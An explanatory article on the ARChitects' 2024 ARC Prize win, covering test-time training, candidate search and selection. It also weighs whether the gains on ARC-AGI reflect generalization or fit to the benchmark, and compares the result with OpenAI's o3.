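# What the ARChitects' Results Suggested About Test-Time Adaptation and Progress on ARC-AGI

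## The benchmark and the ARChitects' 2024 result

ARC-AGI is a family of benchmarks that use small visual puzzles to measure how well a machine handles problems unlike any it has encountered. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019. Programs did badly on it for five years. Then in November 2024, a three-person team called the ARChitects won that year's ARC Prize contest with a score of 53.5% on a hidden set of puzzles, where the best earlier score was 33%.

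The ARChitects entered a fairly small language model. During the test, before answering, it updated its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by training on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles. This is one form of test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a new problem while solving it. The result contributed to a debate, still not quite settled, about whether AI had begun to generalize to new problems or researchers had found a good way to fit one benchmark.

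### What a puzzle asks for

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the contest, gives a very small example in its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* for new entrants. Each digit stands for a colour, 0 is the background, and a slash marks the end of a row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration pair 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration pair 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
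| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to find the one coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. None of the demonstration pairs uses colour 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right. Copying an earlier output gives the wrong grid, so a solver has to work out the rule.

Real puzzles are harder. Grids run up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rule may involve objects, counting or symmetry. A solver typically gets three demonstration pairs and one test input. *01 Business Understanding*, one competitor's project notes, copies out the contest rule allowing two attempts for each test input. The solver scores only if one attempt matches the correct grid in every cell.

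The format follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, since a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that plays a board game very well after millions of games has shown skill, and perhaps little else. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, meaning how much competence in unfamiliar situations it gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge.

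A test of that quantity has to make practice useless, or at least much less useful, so every ARC task has its own rule. The puzzles assume only elementary knowledge, such as the idea of an object or basic geometry. A system's designers must also not know the tasks in advance, or they risk "encoding their intelligence into the solution", as ARC Prize puts it in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

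### The evaluation sets and the contest rules

ARC-AGI-1 originally had 900 tasks, made up of 400 easier public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private evaluation tasks. The organisers score the contest on the private set, which they have never published. In 2024 they added a semi-private evaluation set for commercial models such as GPT-4o, because testing those models means sending the tasks to their owners' servers. The public set was a doubtful substitute because its solutions are on GitHub, a source of training data for language models.

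The organisers meant all the evaluation sets to be equally hard, but soon had evidence that they were not. ARC Prize reported that icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, solved 39% of the public evaluation set and only 17% of the semi-private one. A newer system by the engineer Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43% on the same sets, so the gap varies by method, and a score on one set does not reliably predict the score on another. ARC Prize listed several possible causes, including small samples and solutions that overfit the public examples, but did not settle on one.

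Contestants submitted their code to Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, which ran it with no internet connection. At the launch in June, ARC Prize (2024) gave the limits as one P100, an older Nvidia graphics processor, for up to 12 hours. Kaggle also offered a pair of T4 processors, which the ARChitects used. The organisers later said the public leaderboard, with its $10,000 cost cap, allowed about 1,000 times the contest's compute budget. That implies a budget of roughly $10 per contest entry.

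The computing budget was deliberately tight. With unlimited computing power, a program could try vast numbers of candidate rules by brute force, which would be weak evidence of intelligence on Chollet's definition. The ban on internet access ruled out commercial models and made cheating harder. Any team that reached 85% and published its code would win a Grand Prize.

### How test-time training works

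A language model normally answers by static inference, meaning that its weights are frozen after training. The user can put examples in the prompt, but they don't change the weights. Static inference worked badly on ARC. In an early experiment cited in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), frozen GPT models solved 6.75% of a public test set. Training on ARC-like puzzles beforehand helped less than one might expect. ARC Prize estimated that a strong model fine-tuned on millions of synthetic examples scored about 10%.

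Test-time training (TTT) unfreezes the weights. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe it as a temporary update of the model's parameters during inference, using the examples in the question itself. An ARC puzzle suits this well, because each demonstration pair is a small exercise with its answer attached. In the puzzle above, the program can show the model the first pair and the second input, ask for the second output, and adjust the weights so that 4 4 / 4 4 becomes more probable. Written out, with inputs x and outputs y, training lowers the quantity

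loss = − Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the demonstration pairs. The correct answer to the test input plays no part, so this is not a leak.

Three examples are very few to train on, so the program augments them. It rotates or mirrors all the grids of a puzzle in the same way, swaps colours consistently, or shuffles the order of the pairs. A puzzle with three demonstration pairs and four colours besides the background has 8 orientations, 3,024 recolourings and 6 orderings, or about 145,000 variants. All the variants follow the same rule. Training on them stops the network from memorising three particular grids and pushes it towards whatever stays constant across the variants, though it adds no new information about the puzzle.

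Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the team MindsAI, were the first to use test-time training on ARC, in 2023. It helped them win that year's ARCathon, a predecessor of the ARC Prize, as they recount in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. Other researchers had proposed the method for other problems in 2020.

### The ARChitects' system

Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff, of the University of Mainz, and David Hartmann, of the cloud-computing company Lambda, built their entry around Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, an openly available Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters. It works by transduction: it predicts the output grid directly, cell by cell, without first writing down a rule. (The older and more common approach was program synthesis, a search for a short program that reproduces the demonstration pairs.)

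The team first changed how the model reads a grid. Language models break text into tokens, and the usual vocabularies merge neighbouring digits, so "12" may be one token and "1 2" two. This complicates the reading of a grid of colours. *The LLM ARChitect*, by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, describes cutting the vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, with exactly one token per cell.

The team then did ordinary fine-tuning before the contest run. The main data source was Re-ARC, Michael Hodel's collection of small programs that generate unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks. The team added the public evaluation set and ConceptARC, a set of 176 similar puzzles sorted by concept. For the model that scored 53.5%, the training data came to about 368,000 examples, counting augmented repeats. To save memory, the team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original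 weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

The ARChitects then ran test-time training on Kaggle. They split the hidden test set into two halves, one for each T4 processor, and fine-tuned one model per half on the augmented demonstration pairs of all its puzzles together. This took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 available. The 2024 system therefore did not train a fresh copy of the model for each puzzle, as is commonly described. The team had tried a further round of training on each puzzle separately, but it didn't raise the score enough to justify the running time. Their later systems do train per puzzle. The winning weights had adapted to about fifty unfamiliar puzzles at once, which is still adaptation to new tasks, though a looser kind than a person working through one puzzle at a time.

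The model then had to produce candidate answers. It builds a grid one token at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the whole grid is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If the model always takes the most likely token, one early mistake ruins the rest of the grid. Random sampling avoids that but wastes time because it produces the same grids repeatedly, and it may still miss a correct answer to which the model gives a 10% probability.

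The ARChitects used a depth-first search instead. The program follows one branch of possible continuations, multiplies the probabilities along it, and turns back as soon as the product falls below a cut-off. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model gives the first cell an 80% chance of being red and a 20% chance of being blue. With a cut-off of 17%, both branches survive. If the most likely next cell after blue has a probability of 80%, the blue branch drops to 16% and the search abandons it. The product can't grow as the grid gets longer, so the search finds every complete grid above the cut-off. At 17%, the figure the team gives for 2024 in a retrospective published by Lambda, there can be at most five such grids for any one view of a puzzle.

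The program ran the search on 8 to 16 views of each puzzle (augmented versions made by rotating, mirroring and recolouring it), then undid the transformation on every candidate. A language model reads a grid row by row as a line of text, so the cells of a vertical line are far apart in the text, and a pattern that the model handles poorly in one orientation may be easy in another. The correct grid gets onto the list if it clears the cut-off in any view.

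That leaves several candidates and two attempts. To choose, the program goes back to the same model and asks how probable each candidate is in every view, then multiplies the results. For a puzzle p, a candidate grid s and augmentations T₁ to Tₙ,

score(s) = P(T₁(s) | T₁(p)) × P(T₂(s) | T₂(p)) × … × P(Tₙ(s) | Tₙ(p))

and the two candidates with the highest scores become the two attempts. The 2024 entry used eight views for this step. The numbers below are invented and use three.

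| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Candidate B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.027 |

The averages tie, and B wins on the product. Multiplication punishes a candidate that looks poor from even one angle, which is what one wants if a correct answer should be about as plausible after a rotation as before it. (With only these two candidates both would go in, so the ranking starts to matter when there are three or more.)

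The technique has a name, product of experts, and some theory behind it. In a later paper, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, restate a known result about the geometric mean of the views, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product. Measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a predicted distribution matches the true one and grows as they part. Then

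error of the combination = average error of the single views + log Z

where Z is the sum of the geometric means over all possible grids. Z is never more than 1, so log Z is zero or negative, and it falls further the more the views disagree. Combining the views is thus at least as good, on this measure, as picking one at random. The theorem does not show that multiplying beats averaging, since a plain average carries a similar guarantee. The case for the product over the average is experimental.

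The evidence that the product rule selects better than averaging is fairly good. The team held back 100 puzzles of the public evaluation set and trained a version of the model on the other 300. The correct grid was among the candidates for 80 of the 100, and the product rule selected it for 72.5 (a puzzle with two test inputs can be half solved). Adding the probabilities, which amounts to averaging them, gave 65. In the 2025 paper, on all 400 public evaluation puzzles, the product gave 71.6% and the average 66.6%.

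In the same paper, a much lower cut-off raised the share of puzzles with a correct candidate from 76% to 83.5%, but the final score hardly changed, at 71.8%, and the run took more than six times as long. Past a certain point, then, the extra candidates were mostly wrong grids that the selection step had to reject.

Franzen and colleagues also switched on the system's parts one at a time. The version they used had never trained on evaluation puzzles, and it adapted to each puzzle separately, so it was close to the contest entry but not identical to it.

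| Parts in use | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, two random samples | 18.3% |
| With test-time training | 44.5% |
| With candidates from 16 augmented views | 62.5% |
| With selection by product | 67.6% |
| With depth-first search | 71.6% |

Test-time training added 26 points, the most of any single component. The augmented views, the selection rule and the search together added another 27. Adding the components in a different order might change these figures, but learning each puzzle at test time explains at best half of the improvement. The rest came from a careful procedure for getting answers out of the model and choosing among them. That procedure relies on its designers' prior knowledge that rotating or recolouring an ARC puzzle nearly always leaves its rule intact.

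### The standings

The contest drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. MindsAI had the highest score on the private evaluation set, 55.5%, but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to release its code, according to the winners' announcement by ARC Prize (2024). The ARChitects won first place and $25,000 with 53.5%. Guillermo Barbadillo and a contestant known as alijs followed with 40% each. Nobody came near the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. ARC Prize gives the best score before the contest as 33% in this announcement and 34% elsewhere.

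With only 100 puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects means very little. The ARChitects' last run, which used a model trained on an additional 200,000 synthetic puzzles, also suggests this. It scored 56.5% but finished after the deadline and did not count. The gap of more than 13 points between the top two and everyone else is harder to attribute to luck.

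The ARChitects' 53.5% is well below the 72.5% they measured on held-back public puzzles. Some of the difference may come from the harder private set and from Kaggle's time limit. Franzen and colleagues suggest that the 300 public evaluation puzzles in the training data may also have shared ideas with the 100 held back, inflating the higher figure slightly.

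## Two readings of the 2024 gains: better generalization or a better fit to the test

ARC Prize read the results as progress. When its organisers opened the contest in June 2024, they thought work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) had stalled. By December they described that work as "no longer stalled" and listed test-time training among the new methods behind the year's gains (ARC Prize, 2024). But a score can also rise because developers have learned what a test looks like. If a team trains its model on enough ARC-like puzzles, the hidden puzzles may no longer be very new to it, and solving them may take little generalization.

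### Why frozen weights might not be enough

The optimistic reading includes an explanation of why language models had done so badly. They grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% to about 34%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues point out in *ARC-AGI-2* (2026). On Chollet's account, a trained network stores many learned patterns and answers a prompt by retrieving and blending the ones that fit. A new puzzle may call for two familiar patterns in an unfamiliar combination, such as mirroring a shape and then colouring it by size. With its weights frozen, the network has both patterns but can't combine them. Test-time training combines them by updating the weights, which then amount to a program for that one puzzle. In ARC Prize's words, this serves to "recombine the prior knowledge of the LLM into a new model".

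The theory goes too far if it means that frozen models learn nothing from a prompt. A commenter on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, a post about Greenblatt's 2024 entry, objected that models do at least some useful learning from the examples in the prompt. That seems right, but on ARC such learning has helped little without extended reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper from ARC Prize, reports that base language models were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

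### What the experiments found

Akyürek and colleagues, at MIT, took test-time training apart to see which pieces mattered. Suppose a puzzle has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. Their program turns it into three practice puzzles by leaving out one answer at a time:

- given A and B, predict the output of C
- given A and C, predict the output of B
- given B and C, predict the output of A

It then augments them much as the ARChitects did, up to a limit of 250 practice puzzles. It trains a LoRA adapter on these, which is a small set of added weights like the one the ARChitects used. It trains a new adapter for each puzzle, starting again from the base model.

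The team tried variations on 80 public evaluation tasks, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on ARC-like data. (The paper prints some of these results as percentages, but its own arithmetic treats them as numbers of tasks.)

| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no test-time training | 5 |
| Full test-time training | 29 |
| Without training on the demonstration outputs inside each practice puzzle | 26 |
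| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Single input-output pairs in place of practice puzzles | 18 |
| No rotations, reflections or other transformations | 13 |

Akyürek and colleagues' model solved seven fewer tasks when the tasks shared one adapter than when each had its own. They suspect that puzzles in the same format require conflicting changes to the shared weights. The ARChitects' contest entry shared its weights across about fifty puzzles, so it may have gained less from test-time adaptation than it could have.

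The sixfold improvement in ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) is the rise from 5 tasks to 29. On the full public evaluation set, an 8-billion-parameter model had a smaller gain, from 18.3% to 47.1%, or about 2.6 times. The 47.1% score also relied on voting over transformed copies of each puzzle, so the weight updates may not account for the whole gain.

The MIT team's best result for an 8B model alone, 53.0%, started from a network that a Cornell-led group had fine-tuned. That network scored 29.1% with frozen weights and 39.3% with Cornell's own version of test-time training. MIT's version added per-task adapters, more augmentations and a different voting scheme. With it, the network also solved 73.5% of the puzzles that Cornell's separate program-writing model could solve, up from 42.2%. Direct prediction had seemed to suit a different kind of puzzle from program synthesis,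 but test-time training removed much of that difference.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried test-time training outside ARC, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks such as matching brackets and ordering adjectives. With ten examples per task, it raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Twelve tasks improved by at least two points, and two got worse by at least as much. The gain is modest, but it is hard to attribute to fitting ARC, because the model had no special preparation for these tasks and they can't be rotated or recoloured like ARC grids.

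A small control experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) addresses a different worry, that the extra training merely accustoms a model to grids. The experimenters fitted a new adapter to each of 40 held-out ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and accuracy rose. When they replaced the demonstrations' outputs with wrong ones in the same structure, the gain vanished. If the model were learning only the format, the wrong outputs should have helped nearly as much. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one random seed.

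Cole and Osman measured their gains on the private evaluation set, so their numbers are the cleanest from 2024. Their paper, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, compares three sizes of LongT5, an older and fairly small Google language model. "Voting" means picking the most common answers across rotated and mirrored copies of the puzzle.

| Model | Direct answer | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
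|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, full ARC training | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

For the base model, voting multiplied the score by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled the result. The large model did better than the base model while both were frozen, but fell well behind once both could train on the test puzzles. The models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Still, Cole and Osman conclude that test-time training requires heavy training on ARC-like puzzles beforehand. They argue that this earlier training doesn't just leak solutions but also teaches the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every pair, though a sceptic could accept that the earlier training is necessary and still doubt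 this explanation.

These figures also help assess ARC Prize's 2024 claim that no transduction system using static inference had scored above 11%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% in the same year's results by answering directly, but that was on the semi-private set, and with 100 tasks each of these percentages has a standard error of more than three points. Cole and Osman's large model is a better counterexample because it reached 18% on the private set with frozen weights. Whether that counts as static inference depends on whether voting counts as search. The 11% ceiling was probably a bit low unless static inference is defined strictly, but 18% is still far below 39% or 53.5%.

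In the most systematic study, *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) chose two networks small enough to train from scratch, so they knew everything the networks had seen. VARC, with 18 million parameters, treats a grid as an image. TRM, with 7 million, repeatedly revises its answer. The researchers tested every combination of five pretraining budgets, one of them zero, and four test-time budgets. A test-time budget sets the number of augmented variants of the puzzle (51 or 1,001) and the total number of examples shown to the network (about 15,000 or 300,000 for a puzzle with three demonstration pairs). The table gives each network's scores on the public evaluation set without pretraining and with the pretraining budget that produced its best score.

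| | 51 variants, 15,000 examples | 51 variants, 300,000 examples | 1,001 variants, 15,000 examples | 1,001 variants, 300,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARC, no pretraining | 26.1% | 34.4% | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| VARC, pretrained | 34.3% | 40.0% | 33.1% | 36.8% |
| TRM, no pretraining | 2.4% | 10.4% | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| TRM, pretrained | 29.0% | 33.4% | 31.4% | 37.5% |

Showing the network more examples at test time raised the score in all 20 matched comparisons, usually by five or six points. No other change helped as reliably, and a larger pretraining budget lowered VARC's score about as often as it raised it. The study reports a single run per setting, so the small differences are weak evidence.

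VARC scored a striking 35.5% without pretraining, against 40.0% at best with it. The unpretrained network started from random weights and learned only from the demonstration pairs of the puzzle it was solving. This took about half an hour per puzzle on an A100, while the 2024 contest allowed about seven minutes on a much slower processor. TRM depended far more on pretraining, so the result doesn't hold for small networks in general.

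### Leaked answers and repeated scoring

The simplest sceptical explanation is that the models had already seen the answers. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) argues against the MIT results on these grounds, because the base model's training data is unknown, the test tasks are public, and the synthetic training tasks may overlap with them. Akyürek and colleagues concede that leakage is possible. MindsAI and the ARChitects deliberately trained on public evaluation tasks, which the rules allowed.

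The objection is a good one for the public scores. It is weak against the private scores because ARC Prize has kept those puzzles secret. Cole and Osman's tripling and the ARChitects' 53.5% are both private-set results.

The joint entry from MIT and Cornell, which combined test-time training with program synthesis, scored 62.8% on public tasks but 47.5% on semi-private ones. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than about 10 points as a sign of overfitting, and this one is about 15. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is between five and six points. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private tasks differ more from the training data. That may be true, but the method is meant to cope with unfamiliar tasks, so this is a weak defence of it.

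A better reply is that most systems lost ground on the semi-private set, including ones that nobody had tuned for ARC.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Cornell | 62.8% | 47.5% | 24% |
| Jeremy Berman (Claude writes and revises programs) | 58.5% | 53.6% | 8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt (GPT-4o writes programs) | 42% | 43% | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 21% | 14% | 33% |
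| GPT-4o, direct answer | 9% | 5% | 44% |

The public tasks are evidently easier for many systems, though commercial models may also have been trained on the public solutions. Some of the 15 points therefore reflect difficulty and some may reflect overfitting, but these scores don't show how much each contributes. The team still scored 47.5% on puzzles it had never seen, which makes that score more trustworthy than the public one.

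Hidden puzzles can also become a less reliable test when they are reused. The organisers used the same 100 private tasks in every contest from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals almost nothing about the tasks, but a team that keeps every change that raises its score will slowly adapt to those particular tasks, even without seeing them.

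ARC Prize also ran the ARChitects' 2024 system on a second hidden set, the semi-private tasks, which had played no part in the Kaggle leaderboard. Chollet and colleagues list the score as 56.0%, slightly higher than on the private set. If the team had been fitting quirks of the private set, the score should have dropped on a different hundred puzzles. The result is good evidence that repeated scoring contributed little to the ARChitects' result, though it doesn't show the same for every other team.

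### Puzzles that resemble one another

The remaining objections are harder, because they would apply even if every hidden puzzle had stayed perfectly secret.

Almost half of the private test set may reward computing power more than abstraction. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the set, but all the entries together solved 49%, and nearly all the successful programs relied on brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. The ARChitects' score of 53.5% is not far above that combined result.

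The pooled figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. It counts a puzzle as solved if any of hundreds of teams solved it, while a real entry gets two attempts and has to choose its answers without knowing which are right. No single program came near 49% in the next three years. But we can't tell from a total score which puzzles a system solved, and the ARChitects' successes may well have been mostly among the easier ones.

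A more far-reaching objection is that synthetic data had already covered the kinds of tasks on the test. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Cornell group generated such data. The group wrote 100 to 160 short programs by hand, each of which solves one ARC training task and generates new inputs for it. A language model then combined the descriptions of these tasks into new descriptions and wrote matching code, which produced grids when run. With other sources added, the collection came to 400,000 problems.

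More data of this kind helped about as much as test-time training did. Without test-time training, Cornell's transduction model improved from 19.25% to 29.1% on the public set when the group increased the training data from 200,000 problems to the full 400,000. Test-time training improved the model trained on 200,000 problems from 19.25% to 29.75%. Li and colleagues also found that writing more programs by hand soon stopped helping, and they conjecture that about a hundred already cover essentially all the important concepts. If they are right, hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are new mainly in how they combine known concepts.

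ARC Prize later accepted a version of this objection. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write that developers can "overfit" even a well-protected private set if its tasks are too similar to the public ones and the model has trained on enough similar tasks. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They can't tell how much this helped the model. They were writing about large reasoning models of 2025, but the 2024 contestants trained on the same sort of data.

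The best answer to the synthetic-data objection comes from systems that had no ARC-like training problems to draw on. One is VARC without pretraining. Another is CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time and, as Chollet and colleagues report, solves 20% of the evaluation set. The MIT team even found that results after test-time training improved when it left problems written by a language model out of the initial fine-tuning.

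Synthetic data still adds a lot. VARC's published score is 54.5% with hundreds of thousands of generated examples from Re-ARC. It scored 40.0% when pretrained on the original training tasks alone and 35.5% without pretraining. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but this network seems to reach about two thirds of its published score using only the puzzle itself.

Counting augmentation as "nothing beyond the puzzle" is also open to objection. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that many ARC systems depend on heavy augmentation or hand-designed assumptions. The programmer supplies the knowledge that a mirrored puzzle keeps its rule, and Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill that comes from such knowledge. In the MIT experiment, 16 of the 24 tasks gained through test-time training were lost when the transformations were removed. Keeping the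 test puzzles secret doesn't solve this problem, because augmentation works equally well on hidden puzzles.

One defence of augmentation is that ARC openly allows elementary geometry as prior knowledge, and people bring the same knowledge to the puzzles. Another is that the transformations are the same for every puzzle, so they can't contain the rule of any particular one.

Augmentations can make an unfamiliar rule familiar, though, as Ouellette showed in a controlled experiment. Ouellette trained systems on 14 simple rules, such as flipping a grid or shifting it one column to the right, and tested them on seven others built from the same operations. One of the seven was a shift to the left, which was not among the training rules. But mirroring an example of a right shift produces a left shift, so any system that used augmentation had already trained on it.

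Ouellette used the design of Barbadillo's 2024 contest entry, with a half-billion-parameter language model, and tested it with different parts removed. The full system solved 90% of the test puzzles. Without test-time training, it solved 50%. With test-time training but without the language model's general pretraining, it solved 36%. Removing augmentation as well lowered this to 10%. Ouellette's own program-synthesis system solved 80%. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mostly draws out what is already in a model's weights, and found no substantial evidence that it teaches the model new rules at test time.

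Seven rules and one very small model are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and a network that has seen only 14 rules has little to recombine. The results also fit ARC Prize's reading better than Ouellette's summary suggests. One test rule was to turn the coloured cells green and shift them diagonally. The frozen model, with its pretraining and augmentation intact, solved none of the ten examples, but after test-time training it solved nine. Ouellette calls this eliciting knowledge and ARC Prize would call it recombining knowledge, but both accept that the model already had the knowledge it needed to build on. They disagree about how far a model can get beyond that knowledge, and ARC-AGI-1 is a poor test of this because many of its puzzles need only a single transformation.

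## OpenAI's o3 and whether adaptation needs new weights

Six weeks after the 2024 contest closed, OpenAI passed the ARChitects' score with an early version of o3, usually called the o3 preview. As far as outsiders can tell, its weights did not change during the test. It is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. If a model can adapt to an unfamiliar puzzle by writing out its reasoning, then test-time training is only one way to adapt.

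### The December 2024 test

ARC Prize tested the preview on the 100 semi-private tasks at two levels of computing power that OpenAI had chosen. The model made 6 separate attempts, or samples, at each task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same tasks.

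The six-sample run stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit and took first place. The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 12 points higher.

OpenAI never sold access to the preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other OpenAI models, and it has revised the estimate twice.

| Estimate | Priced as | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
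|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | o1 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

At first ARC Prize published only the 172-fold ratio for the larger run. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, used it to calculate a cost of more than $1.1 million for the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize gave the $3,400 figure in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), and Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs, way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimate had risen to about $30,000. The $200 figure is ten times the original $20 because o1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1. The number of tokens was the same in every estimate. Even the lowest estimate is four times the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people to solve the puzzles.

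OpenAI had also trained the preview on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had no version without this training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. The training may have been light by the standards of the 2024 contest, where the ARChitects used generated variants of all 400 training puzzles and the public evaluation set as well. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind ConceptARC, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that OpenAI had probably not augmented its puzzles, but she wasn't certain.

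### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025 OpenAI released a different model under the same name. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists what had changed:

- It was not the model that ARC Prize had tested in December.
- It accepted images as well as text.
- It had less computing power available per question.
- OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, though it had probably met some ARC material on the internet.
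- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.

The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, where it returned no result for seven puzzles, which were counted as wrong. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because o3 tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

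The missing ARC training may not explain the fall from 75.7% to 53%, because the model and its computing budget changed at the same time. The 53% is still useful because it comes from a model with fixed weights and no deliberate ARC training, and it is about as good as the ARChitects' score on the same puzzles.

### Comparing o3 with the ARChitects

| | ARChitects, 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | o3 preview, 1,024 samples |
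|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | 53.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Semi-private set | 56.0% | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task | about $0.10 | $26 | $4,560 |
| Code | public | secret | secret |
| What adapts to the puzzle | weights | chain of thought | chain of thought |

The usual comparison, 53.5% for the ARChitects against 87.5% for o3, uses scores from two different test sets. The o3 preview ran only on OpenAI's servers, so it could not be used in an offline contest or tested on the private puzzles. On the semi-private set, o3's six-sample run scored about 20 points higher than the ARChitects, a gap too large to be due to chance.

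But the preview cost about $26 per puzzle, some 260 times the ARChitects' ten cents. The ten cents is the contest's budget of roughly $10 per entry, divided among 100 tasks. The ratio is rough, since the $26 is a retail price and the ten cents is the value of processor time, and neither includes training the model beforehand. We don't know what the ARChitects' method would score at $26 a puzzle. In their tests, a wider search hardly raised the score, though more test-time training might have.

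ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of the contest's low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set, compared with the ARChitects' 53.5%.

The expense turned out to be temporary. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) list GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 a task, roughly 390 times less than the big o3 run. They attribute most of the saving to taking fewer samples, but that can't explain all of the drop in cost. They also list Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% for 17 cents a task, while the six-sample o3 run scored lower and cost about 150 times more. Going from six samples to one would cut the cost by at most a factor of six.

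The most important difference for explaining the scores is how open each system is. Franzen and colleagues could switch off parts of their system one at a time and measure how much the score fell. Outsiders studying o3 have only its answers, its token counts and whatever OpenAI chooses to disclose.

### Adapting in text instead of in weights

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, offers cleaner evidence, because a user can make it think for longer without changing anything else. ARC Prize measured it on the semi-private set:

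| o1 reasoning setting | Average tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| Medium | 13,000 | 31% |
| High | 22,000 | 35% |

The score rose by more than half as the text tripled in length. Test-time training stores what the model learns about a puzzle in its weights, whereas here it is stored in the text, which the model uses as input when it writes each new token.

The two are closer than they look. Inside a language model, an attention step condenses the text so far into a vector, and the next step multiplies that vector by a weight matrix W. Say the vector is a without the prompt and a + d with it. Then

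W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

so adding the prompt has exactly the same effect as leaving it out and changing the weights by ΔW. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result of this kind for a standard transformer block. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to newer designs. In its experiments on Google's Gemma 3, a model with altered weights and no prompt produced the same tokens as the original model with the prompt.

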